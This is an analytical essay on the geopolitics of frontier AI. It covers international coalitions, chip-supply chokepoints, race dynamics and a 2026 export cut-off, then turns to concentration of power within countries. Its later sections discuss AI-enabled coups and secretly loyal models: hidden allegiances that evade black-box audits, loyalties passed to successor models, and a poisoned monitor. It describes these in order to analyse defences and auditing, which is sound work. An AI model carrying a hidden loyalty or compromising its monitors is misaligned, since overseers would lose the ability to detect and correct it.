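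How governments act depends on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks in 2023, the national AI safety institutes that followed, and a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Events since then have been mixed. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. VOA reported that in the same week Trump described the technology as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching. If he believes that, he is unlikely to be close to the thresholds in the table.

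### A coalition that others join later

A few countries can agree on common rules, build the institutions to check them, and invite others to join without waiting for Washington and Beijing. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway issued a joint statement that calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. The statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capabilities. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

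The statement's 22 signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and that the statement does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting.

France organised the next step, a meeting on 9 November at which nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. The signatories included Britain, Japan, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results that are safe to publish. The developers also promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond the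 EU's market rules, at least on paper, because it covers models that have not been released.

The companies' signatures matter beyond their number because the coalition reached two of the leading American projects directly, even though the American government did not sign. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) does list Bessent among those who attended. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Google, Meta or Musk's company.

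The French presidency's announcement of the Paris Call gave no timetable and no penalties for signatories that break their commitments, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

The coalition nevertheless grew quickly. Two weeks later, at a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He also proposed making market access conditional on agreement with the coalition's principles, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports.

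That proposal could give the coalition the penalty it lacks, and the penalty would become more effective as more countries joined. A developer that refused to comply would lose its customers in nine countries at first and in eighteen later. Without such a penalty, adding countries has less effect, because a country outside the coalition benefits from safer models whether or not it joins and can leave the costs to others.

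Most countries also give up little by signing. Sierra Leone and Bahrain, for example, have no frontier project that the rules would slow down. A coalition of 18 such countries may have a large combined market and useful expertise in testing, but adding the United States and China would do more to slow a race than the other 18 signatories combined.

Many governments could not check an AI model even if they had the right to. Mediafax reports UN figures showing around 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The Barbados summit did not try to produce a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres instead asked countries to agree within the next year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he proposed a fund to build expertise in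 countries that lack it. Shared testing centres could do the same at lower cost, but countries would then depend on the judgement of whoever ran them.

A coalition can also be designed to keep rivals out. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* interprets an earlier essay by Amodei, from June 2026, as a plan for an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls against autocracies. Such an alliance would need fewer governments to agree, and if it worked, it could gain a large enough lead to spend time on safety. But China would have little reason to admit inspectors from an alliance formed to hold it back. China would also have more reason to fear losing, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater enmity between teams leads each one to take fewer precautions unless it is far enough ahead.

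## How power is shared between countries

The danger to a country of losing an AI race depends on what the winner could do with its lead. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think-tank report on competition between the United States and China, argues that neither would become dominant simply by building AGI. The winner would have to use it for tasks that matter, and it would have to do them at a lower cost than the alternatives. The report lists five ways AGI could shift the balance: faster economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, and the political effects that follow. A loss of control could weaken the country that built the AGI.

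### From capability to power

General-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than any particular weapon, according to a paper on international security from OpenAI. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for sailors to work out their longitude. Its makers meant it for commercial navigation, but it also brought distant countries within reach of European navies.

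How quickly growth changes the balance depends on the growth rate. Suppose one country starts with a quarter of the world economy and grows at rate $g$ a year, while the rest of the world grows at 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's is then multiplied by $(1+g)/1.03$ each year.

| Leader's yearly growth | Years until it has half the world economy | Years until it has 99% |
|---|---|---|
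| 5% | 57 | 296 |
| 30% | 5 | 24 |
| 100% | 2 | 9 |

Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* considers an outcome like the one in the table's last column, in which superintelligence lets the United States produce 99% of world GDP. No large economy has ever doubled every year, and the table assumes that none of the growth spreads abroad. Growth might well spread because, as the paper points out, AI creates value only in combination with factories, workers, expertise and suppliers, and the producers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the benefit. Countries with those inputs could stay economically relevant without building frontier AI if they could buy it on the same terms as American companies.

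Military power could shift faster than economic power, particularly in cyber operations, where a better model can be useful without new factories or ships. According to Dragoman Digest's *Washington pulls its most powerful AI offline* (2026), the director of America's National Security Agency told a senator that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost every classified American system within hours. This account is second-hand and is weak evidence of how well another country's systems would resist attack. But if it is roughly right, a state with sole access to such a model would have a large intelligence advantage almost immediately.

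A country that hosts the best AI companies also has power over other countries, because it can withhold the companies' models or demand something in return for access. ECFR notes that the United States has already used its technological dominance to press Britain, a close ally, for trade and regulatory concessions. Countries have a stronger incentive to withhold models if AI has military uses. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a government that expects AI to be decisive in war will guard its systems closely, even from third countries, in case a rival gets the systems through them.

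### When dispersion keeps power balanced

Power stays balanced if the countries that fear the leader can resist it, alone or together. For example, if four countries have equal AI capabilities, any three can outmatch the fourth. But the United States has 72% of the compute added since 2022, more than twice as much as all other countries combined, so no coalition could balance it on compute alone. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the AI world as bipolar, which fits the gap in capability much better than the gap in compute.

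The United States has less than 72% of the world's power, because nuclear weapons, armies, factories and trade all matter more than AI at present and are much more evenly distributed. How AI is spread across countries becomes important only as AI starts to replace these sources of power.

A gap in AI capability between countries may also matter for some uses and not for others. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models close to the frontier are good enough for most work in manufacturing, healthcare and shipping, while some military uses may need a model that reacts milliseconds faster than the enemy's. A country six months behind another could therefore have hospitals that are just as productive but much weaker air defences.

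### How a lead of months could become decisive

The balance would end if one country gained a decisive strategic advantage. In the usual account, this could start with AI that can do most of the work of AI researchers. The leading project runs many copies of it to find better training methods. The next model is a better researcher, so the improvement after that comes sooner. A rival six months behind eventually builds its own AI researcher, but by then the leader is using a much better one. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow.

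The importance of a lag depends first on the speed of progress. Let capability mean the amount of useful research a project's AI systems can do in a day. If it doubles every $T$ months, a project that is $L$ months ahead has

$$2^{L/T}$$

times the capability of its rival. With a six-month lag and a doubling time of two years, the leader is only 19% ahead. If the doubling time is six months, it has twice the rival's capability, and if the doubling time is one month, it has 64 times as much.

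In this formula the ratio stays the same for as long as the doubling time does. Self-improving AI could make the doubling time shorter and shorter, or good ideas could become harder to find and make it longer. A simple way to represent both is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1+\beta},$$

where $A$ is the leader's capability and $t$ is in years. If $\beta=0$, growth is steady. If $\beta$ is positive, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if $\beta$ is negative, each makes the next one come more slowly. Suppose the leader starts at $A=1$ and the rival follows the same path exactly six months later.

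| | Years for the leader to go from 1 to 100 | Leader's capability relative to its rival's, at the start | The same ratio when the leader reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows ($\beta=-0.5$) | 18 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| Progress is steady ($\beta=0$) | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Progress speeds up ($\beta=0.5$) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 12 |

If the leader stays six months ahead, it ends up with 12 times its rival's capability when progress speeds up, but eventually has only a 5% advantage when progress slows. Whether the leader's advantage "can only grow" therefore depends on $\beta$, and nobody knows its value for automated AI research. One reason to expect diminishing returns is that automated researchers need chips for their experiments, so a thousand of them sharing a data centre may spend much of their time waiting. This limits both countries, but it limits the one with less compute more.

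The table also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the rival could copy each new system within a month when progress speeds up, the leader would have only twice its rival's capability when it reached 100. Theft, or the leader publishing its methods, could shorten the delay this much. Distillation could also help the rival, but only while the leader sells access to its best models. The leader could prevent this by keeping those models for internal use, but it would lose the revenue.

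Governments may seriously consider copying a rival's AI technology. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Open-weight models do less to close the gap between the leading countries and mostly help third countries catch up with China.

Even a large gap in capability would be decisive only if the leader could use it in time. Suppose it takes three years to turn AGI into overwhelming military strength. A rival six months behind would by then have had AGI for two and a half years. The leader's AI may be better throughout, but the rival needs only enough defences, including any nuclear weapons it has, to deter an attack. The leader has a much better chance if it can gain a decisive advantage mostly through software, such as with a cyberattack that disables the rival's data centres.

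A rival also has to know it is behind. CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. It adds that these phases might blur together if AGI has no clear starting point or outsiders can't observe it. A country could then miss its chance to catch up, or panic about a lead its rival doesn't have.

Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that governments should not base their strategy on a single assumption about how AI will develop. One uncertainty they consider is whether catching up is hard, and they think American policy can partly determine the answer.

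### Carnegie's four scenarios for middle powers

Most countries have no prospect of leading, so they have to plan around the progress of others. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that their choices should depend on the speed of frontier progress and on the *frontier premium*, meaning how much better the best AI is than open-weight models and other low-cost substitutes. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios. The two are not fully independent, because training methods that need enormous amounts of compute may both speed up progress and favour the country with the most chips.

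In the Chokepoint World scenario, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds very advanced AI that others can't easily copy. The leading companies learn to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, while American export controls limit China's chip supply. The United States then has both a reason and the ability to restrict its best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect national security agencies to push for tight limits as the models' cyber and military capabilities grow, dividing the world into countries with access and countries without it. Some middle powers may best protect themselves by supplying something the United States can't easily do without.

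Tiered Access presumably refers to the case where progress is slow and the premium is large. Cheap models would be a poor substitute for the best ones, but each month without access would do less harm than in Chokepoint World, and the leader would have less reason to fear what foreigners might do with its models. A middle power would probably do well to negotiate a long-term contract for access and stay on good terms with the supplier.

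Transform or Die applies when AI progress is fast and the premium is small. Every country can get powerful AI cheaply, so no supplier can do much harm by refusing to sell. The danger is that a country's companies, schools and public services change too slowly while its competitors rebuild theirs. The country would probably do more good by spending money on retraining workers and securing computer systems than on training its own model.

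The last of the four, Adopt for Advantage, combines slow progress with a small premium. It is the least threatening for countries without frontier projects. They have time to learn from one another's mistakes, and the benefits go mostly to whoever uses ordinary AI well.

A country may face different scenarios for different tasks. A free open-weight model may be nearly as good as the best American one at drafting letters, but Kimi K3 was well behind in cyber capabilities. So the premium on the best model may be small for a country's offices and large for its cyber defence agency. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend looking for strategies that work in several scenarios, and think leverage at a supply-chain chokepoint would help in almost all of them.

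### The June 2026 cut-off

In 2026, middle powers briefly experienced something like Chokepoint World. In April, Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to selected users, some of whom used it to find and fix software flaws. ORF Middle East observed at the time that institutions outside the United States could not compel a private American company to give them the access their regulators thought their financial systems needed. Anthropic later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. In early June, it also released Fable 5 to the public, with built-in limits to prevent serious harm.

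On 12 June, less than two weeks after Anthropic extended access to partner countries, the American government reversed the policy with export controls that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Brookings explains that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government also restricted OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6. Winter-Levy and colleagues write that the government appeared to "strong-arm" OpenAI into limiting access, and that it barred a public release. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine* describes a government-supervised rollout that OpenAI accepted. The government later lifted the restrictions on both companies. According to The Indian Express' *Best of Both Sides*, the controls on Anthropic's models ended on 1 July, so the cut-off lasted a little under three weeks.

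The apparent motive makes the episode more worrying for allies. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, attributes the decision to domestic cybersecurity concerns, with export controls as the strongest tool available at short notice. If he is right, Washington hardly considered its allies, so good relations would not have protected them. The Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* argues that while laws can restrain a powerful company inside a country, a foreign government that loses access to a model has no higher authority to appeal to.

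The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) argues that the problem is jurisdiction, because whoever has legal authority over the company that owns a model also has authority over the model, wherever it runs. China has similar power over its own developers, which must register their models with the state before public release. The paper's argument is accurate for models that a company runs as a service, but less so for open-weight models that foreigners have already downloaded.

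A cut-off of less than three weeks probably did little lasting economic damage. It mattered as evidence that the American government could and would stop access without much warning. The cut-off would have been far more serious if hospitals and power grids had come to rely on the models, or if AI had been advancing by a generation every three weeks.

#### How other governments responded

Some countries moved closer to Washington. At the G7, the United States had offered frontier models to "trusted partners". In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on secure supply chains for AI, after France had initially opposed it. Japan and South Korea were already members. Membership might make a future cut-off less likely, but it does not change the American government's legal powers.

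China used the opportunity to court other countries. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both this organization and Pax Silica because it needs technology from both superpowers, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, in which the US State Department tells partners that Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives". The draft doesn't name China, so it could also apply to a project among middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

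Other governments tried to act together. Finland and Norway called in September for control of frontier models, and Canada's AI minister asked like-minded countries to form coalitions to build and govern AI. Britain announced stronger cyber defences and said it would consider making companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The events of June were not the only cause, since governments were already worried about dangerous models and about depending on foreign technology.

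Commentators disagree about whether countries now need their own frontier models. Ito (2026), in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, recommends that countries be able to choose among many models and combine them. This protects a country well if one company fails or raises its prices, but less well if a government restricts several companies at once, as the American government did in June, unless some of the models come from elsewhere. Leicht thinks a country would need its own frontier AI if the best systems proved decisive and the United States remained unreliable, although no middle power could afford this alone.

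Brookings recommends a less expensive approach called "modular sovereignty". Middle powers would share some training runs, computing infrastructure and testing. Each would keep control over how it uses AI at home and make sure it could move its data and software between suppliers. They would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, where buyers may care more about whose laws govern the supplier than about price.

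These measures would reduce dependence but not end it. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, has investment from 44 companies and organisations but plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Japan would own the models, but the United States could still block exports of the chips needed for the next generation of models.

### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

The United States doesn't control the whole supply chain. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, finds chokepoints and near monopolies at every layer of AI production. A *chokepoint* is a step that few firms or countries control and others cannot easily replace. Withholding supplies has a much greater effect at some steps than at others.

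| Step | Main holders | First effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American firms | The buyer gets no new chips, but its old ones keep working |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan | Almost nobody gets new leading AI chips |
| The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips | ASML in the Netherlands, with German optics | Factories can't expand, and their existing machines go without ASML's maintenance |
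| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Chipmakers can't finish many of their AI chips |
| Wafers and specialised materials | Largely Japanese firms | Factories use up their stocks |
| Rare-earth processing | China | Makers of magnets and precision equipment use up their stocks |

Countries that hold these positions can use export controls to put pressure on others. A government can require a licence for goods leaving its territory, as the United States did in 2025 for Nvidia's H20 chip for China before changing its policy. American "foreign direct product" rules also cover some semiconductor equipment that other countries make with American technology, so the United States can block sales in which neither the buyer nor the seller is American. The AI Diffusion framework of 2025 extended export controls from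 chips to model weights and sorted countries into tiers of access. The United States has since replaced it with a looser system that gives officials more discretion over each country.

A ban on new chips quickly sets a country back. When the world's stock of AI compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70% of the compute at the end of that year is less than a year old. A country that gets no new chips that year ends it with about 30% of the compute it would have had if it had kept pace. Smuggling, rented chips and domestic production can all reduce the effect, as they have in China.

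Middle powers have leverage because the American AI industry needs Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory. But much of this leverage works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines tomorrow, American companies would keep their chips, and TSMC could go on making more with the machines it already has. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect chokepoints to be most valuable in the scenarios that threaten middle powers most. But they would be less valuable if AI progressed so fast that the race ended before a shortage of machines could affect it. An early threat to stop exports could still work, because an American company planning data centres three years ahead would have to take it seriously.

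Leverage also depends on whether a buyer has another supplier. The Netherlands has more bargaining power over advanced lithography than South Korea has over memory, because Micron could supply some of the memory. Countries that control different steps can still have reason to show restraint, since each can disrupt the others' production.

The United States could also retaliate. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* lists tariffs, less intelligence sharing and a ban on Nvidia exports among the likely responses to an independent frontier project. Leicht wants middle powers to respond by threatening to restrict or divert supplies such as ASML's machines. Brookings thinks that presenting these supplies as leverage would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid, and prefers to treat mutual dependence as a reason for everyone to hold back. A country whose defence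 relies on American troops will probably find the Brookings approach safer, but that approach depends on the US government weighing the long-term costs, which Leicht doubts it will do.

China can retaliate against the same countries. *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* (RUSI, October 2026) warns that agreeing to American export controls would expose the Netherlands to countermeasures from Beijing. A small country at a chokepoint may gain less freedom than its market share suggests, because both superpowers want to decide how it uses its position.

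Countries without a strong position could try to build one. Chatham House suggests that they invest in one or two specialised parts of the supply chain, block foreign takeovers of strategic companies, and offer AI companies specialised capabilities in exchange for guaranteed access to models or compute. This seems realistic for countries that already have a strong chip, materials or energy industry. Few others could build a company as important to the supply chain as ASML within the next decade.

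### The danger of wide availability

Wide access to advanced AI seems to protect against domination by one country, but it also gives more states and groups the means to do serious harm. The exposure effect described earlier concerned projects that might cause a catastrophe while building AI. This danger comes from everyone who can use the AI once it is built, which could be a far larger group.

Suppose a model can help its users carry out an attack that kills millions of people, and each organisation with unrestricted access has an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing such an attack, either deliberately or by letting someone steal the model. With ten organisations, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 1%. With a thousand, it is about 63%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small risk per organisation can become intolerable when many organisations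 have access. A balance of power does little to deter a terrorist group that has no territory to defend and whose members expect to die.

Deterrence could also become less reliable as more states acquire dangerous AI. A government hit by a cyberattack is more likely to identify the attacker if only two states could have carried it out than if fifty could. States with little experience of such weapons may also misjudge how far an attack will spread.

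Much of this danger depends on who can use a model without supervision, and the number of countries with frontier projects is only a rough guide to that. Ten national laboratories with tight security might keep dangerous capabilities from everybody else, but a single company that published its model's weights would make those capabilities available worldwide. Users could then train the model to ignore its safety limits. The danger is therefore a stronger argument against publishing the weights of dangerous models than against having several well-guarded projects in different countries.

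Restricting a new model can give defenders time. If an open-weight model with similar capabilities appears six months later, those with early access have six months to fix the software it could attack. This works less well for biological weapons, because human vulnerabilities can't be patched like software. Countries that lack early access, or the experts to use it, would also be unprepared for the eventual attackers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects the period in which American leadership can shape the spread of AI to be short and probably shrinking, so restrictions are unlikely to work for long unless the frontier premium grows.

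A developer can reduce the danger by running the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and block individual users. Other countries could still use the model and would get most of the benefits. But the developer's government could then order the developer to block a whole country, as allies of the United States discovered in June.

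## How power is shared within countries that host AI projects

AI development can be spread widely across countries while power within each country is highly concentrated. Suppose that five countries each have one AI project, all equally capable and closely tied to their national governments. The concentration index $H$ is then 0.2 across countries but 1, the highest possible value, within each country. If the five projects were instead competing companies in one country, $H$ would be 1 across countries and 0.2 within that country. Counting projects worldwide would not distinguish the two cases, because both have five.

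If five countries each have one AI project, no state can easily dominate the others, but each project has no competitor at home. Citizens who distrust the project can't buy from another domestic one, engineers who object to its conduct can't move to a domestic rival, and a parliament that wants the project's systems assessed may have to rely on the people who built them.

### What a project gains when it has no domestic competitors

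In Forethought's note on a single Western AGI project, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a project would gain power if its domestic competitors disappeared.

A single project would hold resources that are now divided among several, and it would lose the scrutiny of rival developers, who are the outsiders best placed to catch it misbehaving. It would also be under less pressure to show that its systems serve users, because it would not risk losing them to a competitor if its assistant quietly steered them towards the developer's own interests.

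A sole project would also give the public less access to advanced AI. Companies that compete for customers have to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A sole project could keep its best system for internal use without losing sales to a rival. Davidson and Hadshar are mainly worried about how this would affect the balance of power. They expect future systems to let people do far more than they can now, so those without access would lose power relative to the project.

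Finally, Davidson and Hadshar expect the project to become more closely integrated with the government, because the country's president or prime minister has limited attention and would have fewer projects to deal with. The project could then draw on state resources other than AI, and the project and the government would each be less able to act independently.

How much merging a country's AI companies would concentrate power depends on how concentrated power would be without the merger. If one of four companies had automated its research and left the others far behind, merging all four would change little. Having several companies also does not guarantee their independence from the state. In June 2026 the American government restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though the two companies were competitors.

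Concentrated power may also change how its holders behave. People with roughly equal power have to bargain, accept criticism and keep their promises, which helps keep most of them behaving acceptably. The head of a project that nobody can challenge faces much less of this pressure, and the position may attract people who want power for its own sake. Even if the head behaves well, everyone else depends on them continuing to do so.

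### How AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. It focuses on systems far more capable than those of 2025, which would outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

A coup leader has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign or alert the press, and workers can strike. Human soldiers are not a complete safeguard, since over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. But if AI systems replaced most of these soldiers, officials and workers, a leader would need far fewer supporters.

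If the public loses access to the most capable AI systems, a few people can be left with *exclusive access* to them. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American worker works about 1,800. A million copies, each as productive per hour as a human researcher, would therefore do the work of almost 4.9 million people. That is about a quarter of the world's research and development workforce, which Forethought puts at around 20 million full-time equivalents. An executive who controlled those copies could use them to design weapons or plan a political campaign without hiring anybody who might expose the plan. If several companies had similar systems and sold them widely, the executive's opponents would have comparable help.

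When an AI project is close to the government, it is easier for a leader to build an AI workforce that is openly loyal to them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't settle which comes first, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations. This can happen without anyone hiding anything or planning a coup at the start.

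A government may also come to need its citizens less. States funded mainly by oil often become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens, and Forethought suggests that taxes on AI projects could have a similar effect. This could happen however many projects a country hosts, but a government that got most of its revenue from a single project would have an especially strong reason to protect it.

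Forethought thinks that executives or senior officials could use their positions to seize power even in a country with several AI projects, though it considers the risk significantly higher with only one frontier project. Having four AI companies would offer little protection if the army bought all its systems from one of them. Forethought therefore recommends that armies use AI from several independent projects, both to design their autonomous weapons and to operate them.

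### Secret loyalties

The loss of outside scrutiny matters most if someone builds an AI system with a hidden allegiance. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular actor, the *principal*, without operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal could be a company executive, a hostile state or another powerful actor.

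Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the people most likely to use AI to seize power, and describes how one could do it. In this scenario, a chief executive replaces the research staff with AI systems that follow instructions, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on, until an army buys AI descended from it. When the army tests the AI before buying it, the loyalty may have been introduced years before, and the systems that prepared the AI for testing may also be secretly loyal to the executive.

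*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) classifies secret loyalties partly by how wide a range of conditions activates them. A model that misbehaves only when it reads a particular phrase has a narrow loyalty. A coup would probably need an AI with a broad loyalty, which could recognise opportunities to help its principal and work out how to act on each one.

The evidence on secret loyalties so far comes mostly from demonstrations. Kwon and colleagues report that developers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that evade *black-box* audits, in which the auditor sees only a model's answers. They also describe a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is worrying in a widely used product, but it doesn't establish that anyone deliberately gave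 the model a hidden loyalty. In 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to put a sophisticated loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because developers at the time could train only basic deception, and even that took a lot of technical work.

Auditors are more likely to detect secret loyalties if they can examine a model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the records of who changed what. Forethought also recommends splitting the work of training a model between teams and having several people review all the code, so that an insider would need accomplices. Monitoring a model while it runs can limit what it does, but *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to training could compromise the monitor too. It cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model that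 screens for forbidden content.

Whether extra domestic projects help depends on how good the auditors are. More projects mean more independent experts, but also more executives who might try to plant a loyalty. Suppose that each project has a 5% chance of having such an executive and that every project's experts audit every project's models, each with the same independent chance of finding a loyalty. The chance that at least one loyalty goes undetected is then:

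| Chance that each audit finds a loyalty | One project | Four projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

With these invented numbers, four projects are safer than one only if each audit finds more than about 37% of loyalties. The comparison also overstates the benefit of competition, because companies rarely let rivals examine their training data. A government would have to require them to do so, or hire auditors who had gained their expertise at other companies.

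The table treats every undetected loyalty as equally dangerous, but the danger may depend on how much of the army's AI one project supplies. If one project supplies all of it, a single undetected loyalty could give someone control of the whole army's AI. If four projects each supply a quarter, systems from the other three could monitor and resist the disloyal ones. This seems a stronger argument for having several projects than better auditing is, but it isn't decisive. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene in time.

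### Which checks a foreign competitor can replace

Davidson and Hadshar compare one Western project with several, so we have to look at how each check on power works to infer how far a foreign competitor could make up for missing domestic ones.

Foreign competition limits what a domestic AI project can charge, but less so when the domestic project has a large lead. Suppose a customer values the domestic project's model at $100 a month and a foreign model at $70, and the foreign model costs $20. Buying the foreign model would leave the customer $50 better off, so the domestic project can charge just under $50. Without foreign competition, it could charge almost $100. If the foreign model were further behind and worth only $40 to the customer at the same price, the domestic project could charge almost $80.

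Foreign competition does less to make the domestic project release its best system. To keep its customers, the project only has to offer better value than the foreign model. If its foreign competitor is six months behind, it could sell a model that is five months old and reserve the newest one for itself and the government. Four evenly matched domestic companies would find it much harder to hold back their best models, because any of them could win customers by releasing its newest one.

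The government could also bar the foreign competitor from the market, perhaps for good security reasons. Citizens could still run an open-weight model they had already downloaded, so published weights are a more durable check than a foreign online service. But the foreign model might also have a secret loyalty. Banerjee warns that a state that subverted a widely used American model could gain substantial geopolitical leverage while the United States remained largely unaware. The same reasoning applies to a model that a foreign state influenced from the start.

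Scrutiny by a foreign competitor is a poor substitute for domestic scrutiny. The competitor can buy access to a released model and test its answers, but loyalties already demonstrated in AI models can evade this kind of black-box auditing. It can't examine the training data or see a model that the project uses only internally. Courts in the host country are unlikely to order a national project to open its records to a foreign rival.

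Foreign intelligence agencies might discover what inspectors could not. But they might prefer to exploit a weakness rather than reveal it, and if they did reveal it, the public might dismiss the accusation as propaganda. *AI Integrity* (2026) includes states among the actors that might tamper with AI systems, and describes them as having very high technical ability, few budget constraints and the means to recruit insiders. Forethought thinks major adversaries will probably have some insiders in each other's leading projects.

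Foreign competition can weaken the remaining domestic checks. A government that fears a rival has a reason to keep its project secret, restrict its best systems to a few officials and use emergency powers to deploy AI quickly. Forethought argues that war, or the threat of it, could lead to rushed military deployment with too few safeguards. This suggests that a close international race could increase the risk of a coup in each competing country, even while it keeps any one of them from dominating the rest. The size of this effect probably depends more on how hostile the governments are than on how many there are.

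Dispersion between countries is more useful once a coup has happened. Forethought fears that if one country's AI gave it extreme dominance, the leaders of a coup there could effectively control the world. This would be much less likely if other countries had comparable AI and could defend themselves, though the people living under the new regime might still be unable to remove it.

A foreign partner can scrutinise an AI project more closely than a foreign competitor can, because it can have representatives inside the project. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement, under which representatives of the United States, Britain and Canada sat on a joint committee that managed nuclear weapons development. An allied government on a similar committee for AI could ask for audits and object to dangerous uses, though the host country would still physically control the computers.

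### A project that only trains base models

A country could accept a single project but limit what it may do. Davidson and Hadshar suggest restricting the project to training and safety-testing *base models*, the general-purpose models that developers later adapt for particular uses. The project would have to give many private companies access to models close to its best, and those companies would adapt the models and compete to sell products built on them. The project could not itself sell to the public, and the law could also stop it from buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians.

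Letting several companies sell products based on the same model would restore some of the benefits of competition. If six companies did so, each would have to keep its prices down and could lose customers if it served them badly. Their engineers would know the model well enough to notice some kinds of misconduct. Only one domestic project could build larger models, so domestic companies would not race each other to train the next one, but the race with foreign projects would continue.

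The proposal is weaker against secret loyalties. The companies would all build on the same base model, so a loyalty hidden in it could spread to all their products. The project would also need capable AI systems for its own research, so it would have to adapt its newest base model for internal use before anyone else had it. That exception could give its leaders the exclusive access the proposal is meant to prevent. Auditors would have to watch the project's internal systems at least as closely as the models it released.

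The main objection is that all these limits depend on policy. A company with competitors shares its technology because it would lose money otherwise. A sole project would share because a rule required it to, and the government could suspend that rule in an emergency. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop the project from ignoring its limits once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no plan that is nearly robust enough.

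In response to a similar worry, Forethought argues that some safeguards are hard for one side to remove. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and the law could require the legislature to approve the project's senior appointments. Many people who would seize power if it were easy may never try if they have to dismantle several safeguards first. These are good reasons to expect limits to help, but limits work only while courts, legislators and companies still have enough power to resist. Companies that sell the adapted models would at least have a commercial reason to oppose any attempt to cut them off.

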